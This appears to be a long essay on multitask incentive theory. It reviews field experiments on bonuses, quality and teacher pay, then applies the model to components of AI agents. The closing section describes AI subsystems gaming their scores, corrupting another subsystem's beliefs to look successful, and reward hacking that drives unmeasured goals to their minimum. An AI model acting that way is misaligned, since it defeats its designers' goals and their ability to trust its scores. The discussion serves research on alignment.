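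Their other study followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents responding only to the price should have gone back to their old behaviour once it was gone. They may instead have inferred from the fine that lateness was less serious than they had thought. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, offer a general theory of such inferences. When a manager, teacher or parent knows something the other person doesn't, a reward can make a worker think that the task must be unpleasant, or make a child doubt their own ability.

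In 1999, Deci and two colleagues pooled 128 experiments and found that tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on an interesting task by about a third of a standard deviation. Praise increased that time by about as much, and unexpected rewards had no clear effect.

Critics accept many of these findings but dispute what they imply for employers. *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (2013), an article in a journal for pay specialists, argues that popular writers such as Alfie Kohn and Daniel Pink rely on one-sided accounts of the research, and that managers now assume the effect is proven. The typical experiment records what people do in their free time after the rewards stop, but employers usually keep paying. At the car-glass company that Lazear studied, existing workers produced considerably more under piece rates, so any loss of motivation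 was smaller than the direct effect of the pay.

In 2014, Christopher Cerasoli and colleagues combined studies covering more than 200,000 people. People who found their work interesting performed better whether or not they had incentives. Interest predicted the quality of work better than incentives did, while incentives were better at predicting quantity. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that motives matter most for the part of a job that is hard to count.

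For a school district, the main weakness of this evidence is that the experimenters rewarded or fined the same behaviour whose motive they were testing. A test bonus, by contrast, pays teachers for arithmetic results but not for encouraging curiosity. It could make them feel that discussion no longer matters, or leave their interest in it unchanged. The puzzle and day-care results show that the first outcome is possible, but give little indication of how large the effect would be.

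### Telling who cares

Suppose a district pays a rate of 1 to a teacher it believes has β = 2. If the teacher in fact has β = 0, the surplus is 2.33, when a fixed wage would have given 3. A district choosing between that rate and a fixed wage should choose the bonus only if it is at least 64 per cent sure that the teacher cares.

The district cannot easily let teachers sort themselves by choosing a contract. It wants the caring teachers to take the strong bonus and the others to take the fixed wage, but Bénabou and Tirole's result implies that they will tend to do the opposite. To match the strong bonus with caring teachers, the district therefore needs some other evidence of their motives.

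Chaigneau and colleagues suggest that candidates can signal their commitment through sacrifices such as volunteering, donations or an earlier career in badly paid work. In their model, firms can read these signals correctly if pretending is hard enough, even though candidates still distort them. Candidates exaggerate their commitment when firms particularly want committed managers and understate it when firms prefer moderates. If pretending is too easy, this equilibrium may not exist, and firms may no longer be able to tell from the signals who cares.

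Employers cannot rely on flat or low pay to select motivated workers. Carlin and Gervais (2009), in *Work Ethic, Employment Contracts, and Firm Value*, show that flat pay suits diligent managers because it spares them risk, but that it also attracts people who intend to shirk and people who lack the skills for the job. A low salary may put off those who only want the money, but it may also leave the job unfilled. Delfgaauw and Dur analyse this trade-off for an employer who cannot observe applicants' motivation. Higher pay makes the job more likely to be filled, but it also affects how motivated the person hired is likely to be and how much more the employer pays than necessary.

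A job that appeals to people with strong views may attract the wrong ones. In Prendergast's model, if applicants disagree enough about how officials should treat clients, the job attracts both the people the employer most wants and those it least wants, while people with moderate views don't apply. Stronger incentives make any given official work harder but can also attract people who do the job only for the money, lowering average motivation.

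Field experiments have had mixed results on whether higher pay deters socially minded applicants. In Mexico, Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi (2013) helped to advertise public-sector jobs at 5,000 pesos a month in some places and 3,750 in others. The higher salary attracted more able applicants, who were no less committed to public service. In Uganda, Erika Deserranno (2019) varied what applicants for village health work heard about likely earnings. Higher figures drew more applicants but discouraged the most socially minded, and the more socially minded recruits stayed longer and performed better. The Mexican jobs paid a fixed salary, whereas the Ugandan workers earned money by selling health products, so a high figure may have made their job look more like sales than service.

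Competition for talent makes selection harder still. In Bénabou and Tirole's main result, workers differ in hidden ability instead of hidden motivation, and firms compete for the most able by offering large bonuses. These bonuses are worth more to people who produce more, but they pull effort away from unmeasured work. A firm that cut its bonuses while rivals kept theirs would risk losing its best people. Bénabou and Tirole quote the Salz Review, a 2013 inquiry into misconduct at Barclays, which advised the bank to look beyond candidates' financial performance and assess how well they fitted its values. However, Barigozzi and Burani (2013), in *Intrinsic Motivation in the Labor Market*, study a firm that cannot observe applicants' ability or motivation, and find that total welfare is highest when motivation is strong but matters less than ability.

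## What happens when people are paid for only part of their work

Whether a school district needs any of these remedies depends on k, the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Estimating k is hard because nobody at the workplace measures the work that might suffer. Researchers have to measure it themselves, and workers who find out may take more care than usual.

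### Secret inspectors in Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, got round this by hiring inspectors whom the workers did not know about. Between 2009 and 2012 they ran nine sessions at five manufacturers in Fujian province, China. The 126 workers packed clocks, alarms and attachments for GPS devices, or did simple assembly work on clock mechanisms. Managers counted what each person produced but checked the quality of at most 5 per cent of the items and kept no record of who had made which, so workers risked little by being careless. The secret inspectors checked every item and noted who had made it, working in a separate room or after the workers had gone off duty.

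A session usually lasted three days. On the first day, the researchers recorded output and defects without changing anything. They then picked half the workers at random and offered them a bonus for the second day, while the other half got only a letter thanking them for their hard work. On the third day the groups swapped. Workers earned the bonus for each item above an hourly target, which was on average 24 per cent higher than first-day output. In one session, workers wedging parts into clocks earned an extra 0.2 yuan for every piece over 700 an hour. Everyone also received their normal pay, an hourly wage at three of the firms and a piece rate at the other two.

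*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* by Hong, Hossain and colleagues uses 2,272 hourly observations, which allow two comparisons. The 2013 version emphasises the change from the first day. The revised version (2015) compares the bonus with the letter, which separates the effect of the money from the effect of the attention.

| Normal pay | Output, against first day | Output, against letter | Defect rate, against first day | Defect rate, against letter |
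|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | +25.6% | +16.2% | +61.3% | +72.4% |
| Hourly wage | +50.1% | +29.0% | +97.2% | +97.0% |
| Piece rate | +4.9% | +3.7% | no significant change | no significant change |

The bonus raised output and lowered quality, as Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted, but the loss of quality appeared only among workers on an hourly wage. The published version by Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) also finds a statistically significant trade-off only under a flat base wage.

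The letter raised output by a surprising 21.1 per cent among hourly-paid workers and left their defect rate almost unchanged, so they could evidently work a fifth faster without making more mistakes. The bonus pushed them well beyond that speed, where some extra mistakes may have been hard to avoid. It makes little difference to the employer whether workers chose to take less care or were going too fast to take it, since a bonus for quantity lowers quality either way.

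### How much quality the factories lost

The figure of 97 per cent comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate, which is the number of faults as a share of all the faults a worker could have made. About a quarter of the hours had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so Hong and colleagues added a ten-millionth to every rate. On that scale, going from no defects to a rate of 1 per cent counts as a far bigger change than going from 1 per cent to 2, so the figure does not mean that defects doubled. Hong and colleagues report that the size of this adjustment does not affect their conclusions and that the raw defect rate gives qualitatively the same result, but the simple averages suggest a smaller effect.

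| | First day | Letter | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage: items per hour | 68 | 89 | 117 |
| Hourly wage: defect rate | 1.9% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Hourly wage: hours in which workers met the target | 8% | 51% | 87% |
| Piece rate: items per hour | 568 | 576 | 595 |
| Piece rate: defect rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Piece rate: hours in which workers met the target | 15% | 23% | 31% |

On average, hourly-paid workers' defect rate was about a third higher with the bonus than with the letter. These averages mix different products, so they are only a rough guide, but both columns cover the same workers doing the same jobs.

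Whether the bonus was a bad deal depends on how much a fault costs. Hourly-paid workers made about 28 more items an hour with the bonus than with the letter. If each item could go wrong in only one way, they also made about 1.6 more faults an hour. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus itself, the factory would then lose money only if a fault cost more than the value of 17 items. But each item at the alarm factory had five steps that could go wrong, which lowers that threshold to about 3.5 items. A loose circuit in an alarm could easily cost more than that, though a badly folded instruction sheet costs almost nothing.

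Hong and colleagues find that output net of defects rose, but they do not assess whether the scheme was profitable. The bonuses were generous, at about 40 per cent of normal pay. At one piece-rate site, the average worker earned an extra 25 yuan on a day's pay of 60 to 65, so an employer there would have paid a lot for very little extra output.

The bonus also lasted only one day for each worker. Its effect did not fade during that day, but people may not be able to keep up such a pace for a year. A permanent bonus would also give customers time to complain and managers time to tighten their inspections.

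### Why the base wage matters

Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already producing nearly as fast as they could, while the hourly workers had plenty of unused capacity. The same bonus therefore sped up the hourly workers a lot but the piece-rate workers hardly at all, so the piece-rate workers' care declined less.

This explanation needs an assumption missing from the basic multitask model. In the quadratic example, equal increases in the piece rate displace equal amounts of unmeasured effort, so a worwho already earned a piece rate would respond to a bonus as strongly as one who did not. To get a weaker response, Hong and colleagues assume that the burden of working faster rises more and more steeply, so each further increase in the rate raises speed by less.

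Their model also implies that piece-rate workers should be more careless than hourly workers before any bonus, because their normal pay already rewards speed. But on the first day their defect rate was 0.1 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent for hourly workers. The two groups made different things, so this hardly refutes the model, but it does show how much they differed. The researchers assigned the bonus at random, but not the base wage. They argue that the workers had not chosen these jobs for the pay system, since the tasks were low-skilled support work, and that managers saw no fundamental difference between the groups. They accept that years under one system or the other might have changed how people worked.

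The target may also have contributed. Piece-rate workers met it in only 31 per cent of the hours in which they could earn a bonus. They earned nothing extra in the other hours, and a worker who had no hope of reaching the target had no reason to change how they worked.

It is also possible that piece-rate workers did give up some quality but the experiment was too small to detect it. Among hourly workers, each 1 per cent of extra output came with about 2.2 per cent more defects. At the same ratio, an output gain of 3.7 per cent would have raised piece-rate workers' defects by about 8 per cent. The estimate for the whole sample has a standard error of around 30 percentage points, so a rise of that size would have been almost undetectable. Piece-rate workers may be just as willing to trade care for speed, and the bonus may have failed to speed them up.

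A study that finds no harm to unrewarded work therefore provides very little evidence about k if the reward did not change the rewarded work either. Hong and colleagues mention research on American health plans in which performance pay had no noticeable effect on either the rewarded or the unrewarded aspects of care. Two trials of bonuses for American teachers, in New York and Tennessee, likewise found no effect on pupils' learning. Employers might take such results as evidence that bonuses are useless, but not as evidence that bonuses don't harm unrewarded work.

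### Work that the employer can see

Several other field experiments, including the tree-planting experiment by the economist Bruce Shearer, raised output without lowering quality. Hong and colleagues think the main reason is that workers in most such studies knew their employer could see the quality of their work, even though their pay did not depend on it. Workers who hope to keep their jobs have a reason to take care. In some workplaces, quality also affected pay directly. At the car-glass company that Edward Lazear studied, fitters on piece rates had to replace any badly installed windscreen at their own cost.

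Tanjim Hossain and John List offered quantity bonuses in a Chinese factory for tasks whose quality managers could observe, and found no sign that workers gave up quality. Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor paid reviewers for the *Journal of Public Economics* to submit their reports by a deadline. The reports arrived much sooner, and the reviewers' recommendations to the editor, who knows their names, were as good as before. The reviewers cut back only in their comments to the papers' authors, who don't know their names, and those comments became slightly shorter.

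Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015) present a stronger challenge in *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*. They describe the evidence that workers neglect what they aren't paid for as mixed, and try to explain why. In their experiments, workers on a piece rate did better-quality work than workers on a flat wage. The multitask model predicts the opposite whenever speed and care are substitutes.

Paying for quantity could improve quality if workers do not know how closely their employer checks their work. An employer who could not check would be unwise to pay by the piece, because workers would rush. A new worker offered a piece rate may therefore infer that the employer does check, and take more care.

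This effect can only last while workers are unsure how closely their work is checked. The Fujian factory workers were regular employees who knew how light the inspections were, so they learned nothing new from a bonus. The temporary workers in some of the other experiments knew much less about the checks. Even they would presumably notice in time that nobody had complained about their mistakes, and an employer who relied on the effect for long would have to start inspecting.

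An earlier experiment by the same team gave more support to the standard theory. In *For love or money?*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and Gneezy also measured every kind of effort without the workers' knowledge, and found that workers responded to pay largely as the theory predicts. They tested gifts from the employer as well. Workers who received a generous gift put more effort into what the employer could see and less into what it could not. When the employer treated workers badly, they reduced both kinds of effort. An employer who relies on goodwill to get the unmeasured work done may therefore be disappointed.

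Workers sometimes respond to the gift of generous pay by improving the quality of their work. Hong and colleagues cite one study in which workers responded to a high piece rate by improving quality that did not affect their income, and another in which data-entry workers on a high flat wage became more accurate but did not enter more data.

### Unrewarded subjects in Indian schools

The best evidence against neglect of unrewarded work in schools comes from the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) randomly assigned 300 government-run rural primary schools to three groups of 100. One group was offered bonuses based on each teacher's own results, another was offered bonuses based on the whole school's results, and the third was offered none. Teachers earned 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in their pupils' average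 mathematics and language scores above a threshold, which was 5 points in the first year. A 10-point improvement that year was worth 2,500 rupees, nearly a third of a month's salary, though the average bonus was about 3 per cent of annual pay.

After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. The average of the two, 0.22, would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Individual bonuses raised scores more than school-wide ones, by 0.28 standard deviations compared with 0.15.

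Pupils in the bonus schools also did significantly better in science and social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus. If teachers had taken time from these subjects to drill arithmetic and reading, scores in them should have fallen. The researchers found no other signs of harm. Weak pupils were no more likely to miss the tests, and there was no evidence of gaming.

The scheme's design helped to prevent gaming. Outside teams ran the tests and checked each pupil's identity, and a pupil who dropped out counted against the teacher. Bonuses depended on the average improvement of the whole class, so teachers could not ignore any pupil completely. Pupils also did better on the "conceptual" questions, which made up about 30 per cent of the total and tested familiar skills in unfamiliar ways.

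Muralidharan and Sundararaman had expected that a bonus might be fairly safe here, for two reasons based on the multitask model. First, teachers' default effort was low. In a national survey of Indian primary schools, a quarter of teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were doing any teaching, so a bonus could draw on a lot of idle time and would displace little good teaching. Second, exams are so central to Indian schooling that preparing for them may not differ much from teaching well, so pupils would lose little if teachers shifted towards exam preparation.

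Teachers knew that the unrewarded subjects, science and social studies, would also be tested. In the first year they learned of these tests only a week beforehand and were told that they were purely for research. In the second year they knew in advance that the tests were coming and that the results would not affect their bonus. Staff also visited all the schools unannounced, six times in the first year and four in the second. Schools without bonuses received the same visits, so the visits cannot explain the difference between the two groups, but they may have discouraged the most obvious kinds of neglect.

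Science is also very different from curiosity as an unrewarded task, because one teacher in these schools usually takes a class for every subject, and a child who reads better will find a written science test easier. The experiment therefore shows that a bonus for two exam subjects can help two others, but it does not show what happened to anything that would not appear on an exam.

### Narrow gains in Kenya

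Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied a similar scheme in western Kenya and found much less spillover. A Dutch charity picked 50 of 100 schools at random and offered their teachers prizes for two years. The prizes were suits, tableware, tea sets and bed linen worth between 21 and 43 per cent of a month's salary, and depended on the whole school's results in the district exams.

By the second year, program schools were ahead by 0.22 standard deviations on the formula that decided the prizes. About two thirds of this came from getting more pupils to sit the exams. To discourage schools from dropping weak pupils, the formula gave anyone who missed a multiple-choice paper a score of 15 out of 100, but a pupil who guessed could expect 25. Although more pupils took the exams, no fewer dropped out of school.

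The other third of the gain on the prize formula came from higher scores on the district exam, which rose by about 0.14 standard deviations. The charity also set its own exam, which did not count towards the prizes and in the second year mostly asked pupils to write in the answers instead of choosing from a list. Scores on that exam did not change. Pupils in program schools did relatively better on its few harder multiple-choice questions, which suggests that they had learned exam technique, such as never leaving a blank. A year after the scheme ended, the gain on the prize formula had disappeared.

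Teachers' behaviour was consistent with this. They were absent about 20 per cent of the time with or without the prizes. Three quarters of those interviewed said they had set more homework because of the scheme, but their pupils reported no difference. The number of extra exam-preparation sessions did increase. In Kenya, these usually take place in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays.

Nothing in the results of the Kenyan scheme shows that unrewarded work declined. Attendance, homework and teaching methods stayed much the same, and Glewwe and colleagues found no negative effects that would suggest narrow and broad skills were competing. Teachers seem to have used their own evenings and holidays for the extra sessions. The scheme disappointed because the measured gains were worth less than they looked, which is closer to gaming the measure than to neglecting other work.

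The estimates are also imprecise. After controlling for earlier scores, the effect on the charity's exam could plausibly have been anywhere from a loss of 0.14 standard deviations to a gain of 0.11. The difference between the two exams is not statistically significant either, so the contrast with India is less clear than it first appears.

Several American studies found similarly narrow gains. Glewwe and colleagues cite Daniel Koretz's estimate that a scheme in Kentucky raised scores by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined teachers' rewards, and by much less on another test. In Chicago, a policy that put low-scoring schools on probation raised scores most in the skills the exam covered, and some schools improved their results by moving more pupils into special education.

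### When the unpaid work suffers

The table sets out the cases in which the rewarded work clearly responded, together with the piece-rate workers for comparison.

| Study | Unrewarded outcome | Could the employer or sponsor see it? | Change in rewarded work | Change in unrewarded work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, hourly wage | Freedom from defects | No | Output up 29% | Clearly worse |
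| Hong and colleagues, piece rate | Freedom from defects | No | Output up 3.7% | No detectable change |
| Chetty, Saez and Sándor | Quality of recommendations | Yes | Much faster | No detectable change |
| Muralidharan and Sundararaman | Science and social studies | Yes, through research tests | Scores up 0.22 SD | Better |
| Glewwe and colleagues | A separate exam | Yes | Scores up 0.14 SD | No detectable change |

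How hard people work without incentives explains part of the pattern. The hourly-paid factory workers got about 98 per cent of their steps right on a fixed wage, so their accuracy had room to fall. The Indian and Kenyan teachers, on average, were doing much less than their jobs required. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that incentives do little harm in that situation, so the two school experiments offer little reassurance to a district full of conscientious teachers. Those teachers are more like the hourly-paid workers, because they do useful work that nobody pays for or checks.

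Slack is harder to interpret because it has two opposing effects. It lets people do more measured work without taking time from their other work, as Kenyan teachers did by giving up their evenings. But it also makes them respond more to the reward. Among the factory workers, quality fell most for those with the most slack and did not detectably fall for those with almost none. Slack therefore makes displacement avoidable but doesn't prevent it. When the letter arrived, the hourly-paid workers used their slack to work faster without producing more defects, but once extra speed earned them money, they took less care.

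Whether two tasks are complements can depend on how the agent chooses to raise the measure. Teaching a child to read better also helps with science, but teaching a child never to leave a blank helps only with multiple-choice papers. The Indian and Kenyan schemes both led to more exam preparation and neither improved attendance, yet only the Indian one produced clear gains beyond what it rewarded. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that differences in teacher training, in the tests or in the strength of individual rewards might explain this. They add that some of the Indian gain could reflect exam technique, since the tests in other subjects also included multiple-choice questions. A principal therefore cannot treat k as a fixed property of the job. A test that is hard to coach for should make methods that also help with other tasks more attractive, and so lower k.

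The evidence most consistently supports the idea that workers maintain quality when they believe somebody is watching. It comes from the reviewers, the two sets of tasks in the same Chinese factory, and the workers who did better work on a piece rate. Most of it compares different jobs or different studies, though, and jobs where quality is easy to see may differ in other ways. A cleaner test would be to give workers in the same job the same quantity bonus and tell only half of them that inspectors were checking every item. Varying the base wage at random in the same experiment would also show whether slack matters as much as Hong and colleagues believe.

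Hong and colleagues advise principals who cannot pay for every part of a job to observe the unpaid parts and perhaps publish the results. This costs less than paying bonuses for every part and avoids having to decide how much each is worth. However, teachers may still coach for a published score that affects their careers. For a school district, the advice is most useful in subjects such as science, where a test already exists. Encouraging curiosity is more like the clock packers' care with each box, but even a secret inspector could not easily measure it.

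## The case that components of an agent would neglect its unmeasured goals

The factory workers who packed clocks faster and less carefully had their own reasons to save effort, but a component of a larger agent may have none. Anyone who expects the component to neglect unmeasured goals has to explain why it would, without assuming that it gets tired or wants money.

In *Subsystem Alignment*, an essay that later became part of *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2018) give three reasons why an agent might contain components that work against each other: subgoals, pointers and search.

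### Why components have narrower goals

Subgoals arise when an agent splits up a job that is too big to solve in one piece. The house-builder's stair component is too simple to hold the whole goal of building good houses, so it needs a narrower target that still serves that goal. A score can provide this target, but it can depend only on evidence that reaches the rest of the system. If the evidence is a drawing of the stairs, the component can score as well with a flattering drawing as with a good staircase. Demski and Garrabrant sketch an agent in which one subsystem forms beliefs and another acts, using those beliefs to judge its own success. If the acting subsystem becomes much more capable than the other, corrupting the beliefs may be its easiest way to be judged successful. They conclude that a design should not rely on its subsystems staying equally powerful, so an auditing component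 is a safeguard only while it can keep up with the components it audits.

Nobody can design every component by hand, so at some point the designer searches by trying many candidates and keeping those that score well. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a search for something that makes good pizza may settle on a component that aims at kneading dough and chopping ingredients. Those aims helped in the cases the search checked but may not help elsewhere. The component's aim can therefore differ from the score, which can itself differ from the real goal.

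One reply is to reward every component for the whole result. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this to the economists' idea of selling the firm to the agent, who then gains or loses from everything the firm does. They suggest that a system for tagging photographs on a social network might also earn reward for the network's size and lose it for bad publicity. Similarly, the stair component's score would depend on the price of the finished house.

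The drawback of a shared reward is noise. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of methods for training teams of language-model agents, explains that when all the decisions in a run share one final reward equally, any one decision's contribution becomes harder to tell from chance as the run gets longer. If a hundred components each add an independent random amount of similar size to the result, each accounts for only about 1 per cent of its variation. Designers therefore add narrower rewards. Kimi K2.5, a system from the Chinese company Moonshot, can direct up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 steps, and the reward for its directing component includes separate terms for working in parallel and for finishing. These narrower rewards resemble the school district's test, whereas a shared reward resembles its record of pupils' long-term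 outcomes, which is faithful but very noisy.

A designer can also try to give each component a score that tracks the whole system's result. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Optimas* for systems that chain language models, search tools and other programs. For each component, they took pairs of possible outputs, ran the rest of the system on both, and trained a scorer to prefer the output that led to the better overall result. They updated the scorers as other components changed, and kept a change only if it improved the overall result on a small set of test cases. Across five systems, their method beat strong alternatives by about 12 per cent on average.

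These experiments are good evidence that components can serve a whole-system score. But the whole-system score they use is itself a measurement, and if it omits whether a house is pleasant to live in, every local score trained on it will too. Better local scores can therefore fix the staircase that blocks the kitchen door only if the whole-system score accounts for blocked doors.

### The economic model inside one agent

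The table sets out how the multitask model applies to a component.

| In the economic model | Inside a whole agent |
|---|---|
| Principal | The whole agent, or the designer who sets its scores |
| Agent | The component |
| Pay | Whatever depends on the score, such as budget, influence, further training or survival |
| Effort | The computation, time, memory or materials that go into a task |
| Cost of effort | What the same resources would have achieved on another task |
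| Default effort | Work towards the whole agent's goal that would continue if the score had no effect |
| Noise | Changes in the score that come from chance or from other components |

Incentive strength is how much of the component's budget, training or chance of survival depends on one more point of score.

The analogy depends mostly on two assumptions: that a component's tasks compete with each other, and that the component would put some effort into the unmeasured task by default. The teacher's bonus did harm only by displacing discussions that would otherwise have happened. If a component's tasks do not compete, scoring one does not reduce effort on the others. If the component would put no effort into the unmeasured task by default, it will neglect that task with or without the score, so giving the score less weight will not help.

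Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had already applied Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to whole AI systems. A designer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but can hardly reward it for letting other drivers in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers may have to weaken the reward for arriving quickly, and should sometimes leave out an easily measured outcome altogether. They recognise that an AI system, unlike an employee, has no goals until its designer supplies them, but argue that a conflict arises as soon as the system acts on a stated reward that differs from what the designer wants.

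### The nearest door

A component can get a perfect score and still harm the whole. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes a robot that starts in the left-hand room of a small maze and has to reach a goal in the right-hand room. Each move carries a penalty of 1. The programmer splits the job into two subtasks, leaving the left-hand room and then going to the goal.

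The left-hand room has two doors. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. Suppose the robot is 3 moves from the lower door and 5 from the upper. The score for leaving the room counts only the moves made inside it, so the component takes the lower door. The whole trip takes 9 moves, instead of the 7 it would have taken through the upper door.

Dietterich calls a plan recursively optimal if each subtask does the best it can by its own score, given how the subtasks below it behave. A plan is hierarchically optimal if no other plan that divides the job the same way earns more in total. Leaving by the lower door is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. Dietterich still aims for recursive optimality because a subtask that ignores its context is easier to learn and can be reused elsewhere, even though ignoring the context also causes the mistake of leaving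 by the lower door.

The programmer can correct the mistake by giving the component a penalty of 2 for leaving by the upper door and 6 for leaving by the lower one. The totals for the two routes are then 7 and 9, so the component takes the correct door. This remedy improves the measurement, and it works perfectly if the programmer knows both penalties. Dietterich describes earlier methods for learning the penalties, but one requires solving the divided problem repeatedly, which can take as long as solving the undivided problem, and another is also very slow. In practice, the programmer has to supply the penalties.

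A poor guess can cause a much worse problem than a detour. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer counts the second subtask as complete when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the right-hand room. Unless the robot is near the goal, it walks back and forth between the rooms forever. Both components succeed every time without gaming, because the robot really does leave each room.

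Giving a component a little credit for a means to an end can also produce very bad results. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study an agent that must go through an unrewarding intermediate step to reach a valuable goal, after which it usually waits a long time for another chance. For the house-builder, suppose that a period spent building stairs has a reward of −1, a finished house has a reward of 20, and the wait for a new plot averages 100 periods. Finishing a house at every opportunity then earns about 0.19 a period.

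Now suppose the score gives 1 point for each period of stair-building and the full 20 for a house. A builder who finishes houses scores about 0.21 a period, while one who builds stairs forever scores 1. Building stairs forever actually loses 1 a period, the worst the agent can do. Marklund and colleagues prove that in their example any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends leads to this outcome if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. The proof covers only that example, and the failure requires a step the agent can repeat indefinitely.

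The maze robot and the endless stair-builder get no private benefit from their work and find no kind of work unpleasant. They also have no default effort for a score to divert. Without its score, the component in the left-hand room would have no reason to prefer the upper door. These examples therefore show components ignoring what their scores omit, as a teacher with no interest in students' curiosity would.

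### A limited budget in place of tiredness

For a score to draw effort away, the tasks have to compete. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, replace the burden of work with a limited budget. Their agent has B units of some resource, such as computation, to divide among N tasks, and an evaluation covers K of them. Putting eᵢ units into task i produces a result gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns, and each unit of result is worth wᵢ to the principal. The agent behaves as if it were maximising the sum of w̃ᵢ·gᵢ(eᵢ), where

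w̃ᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured task,

w̃ᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured task.

Here rᵢ is the task's weight in the score, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the score rather than on the principal's own goal. Wang and Huang's argument requires only that the agent's behaviour fits this description, whatever happens inside it. They model a whole AI system and its designer, but the algebra is the same for a component and the agent it belongs to.

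The agent divides its budget so that the last unit earns the same on every task, or

w̃ᵢ·gᵢ′(eᵢ) = μ.

The common value μ is the return a unit of budget would bring elsewhere, and it plays the same role as tiredness in the teacher example. The unmeasured tasks have lost the most weight relative to the ideal weights wᵢ, so they get less than their ideal share of the budget (Wang and Huang's Proposition 1).

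Suppose there are 10 units of effort to divide between two equally valuable tasks, only one of which is measured. Each task's result is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the score counts the measured task at its true value.

| λ | Units on the measured task | Units on the unmeasured task | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 5% |
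| 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 23% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 29% |

A component with a modest weight λ on its score does little harm, because near the ideal split a unit of work is worth almost the same on either task. Almost all of the harm occurs when λ is high. Wang and Huang also accept that the distortion is smaller when work on a measured task improves an unmeasured one, as better reading seems to have helped with science in the Indian schools.

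Tasks can compete for reasons other than a budget. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) compares Holmstrom and Milgrom's interacting costs to limits on which combinations of qualities an AI model's output can have. For example, a staircase cannot be both very gentle and very compact, however much computation goes into the design.

Selection can produce the same displacement even if no component divides its effort. Suppose the house-builder draws up many stair designs and keeps the one with the highest score. Assume that score and fit with the rest of the house both follow bell curves across the designs, with correlation ρ, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. The expected fit of the chosen design is then ρ times its score. The best of 100 designs scores about 2.5 on average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. If ρ is −0.5, the best of 100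 fits the house on average 1.3 standard deviations worse than a randomly picked design, and the best of 10,000 fits 1.9 worse.

In the teacher's case, u extra units of measured effort changed unmeasured effort by −k·u. Here −ρ takes the place of k, although a drawing has neither effort nor preferences. If ρ is positive, the same search also improves the fit. So the case for neglect by selection, like the case against a test bonus, depends on more of the measured thing tending to mean less of the other.

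### When nothing ties the agent to the goal

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse an agent whose only goal is its score, which corresponds to λ = 1. Their robot changes the world step by step to raise a score that depends on only some of the attributes people care about, and limited resources force it to trade attributes off against one another. They prove that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by trading away a little more of it.

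Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the score is the sum of revenue and engagement, and no amount can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls.

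The size of the loss depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can sink far enough and if pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Any reward for the measured attributes, however small, leads to this result, just as the penny bonus in Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 was enough to end all careful work.

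One proposed remedy is to stop the robot from changing the attributes that its score omits, which resembles an employer's ban on competing activities. The other is to keep rewriting the score. If people regularly rebuild it around the attributes that currently give the most value for the resources they use, and if the robot moves slowly and wastes nothing, each step is an improvement. If the score is chosen somewhat differently, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

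In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people can put any attribute into the score, just not all of them at once, like a school district that can test only three of its ten subjects each year. The second remedy, rotating what is scored, relies on this. A whole agent could rescore its components far more often than a district rewrites its tests, but rotation would not directly help a goal that no score can ever include. Holding such a goal constant requires some way of noticing that it has changed.

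### Whether neglect grows as coverage shrinks

Wang and Huang make a stronger claim about AI agents that use tools. Any two tools can interact, so an agent with 10 tools has 45 pairs and one with 100 has 4,950. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, coverage (the share of what matters that the evaluation measures) falls towards zero. They conclude that the distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a given level of coverage (Proposition 2). The same would apply to a whole agent with many components, since each new component can interfere with all the existing ones.

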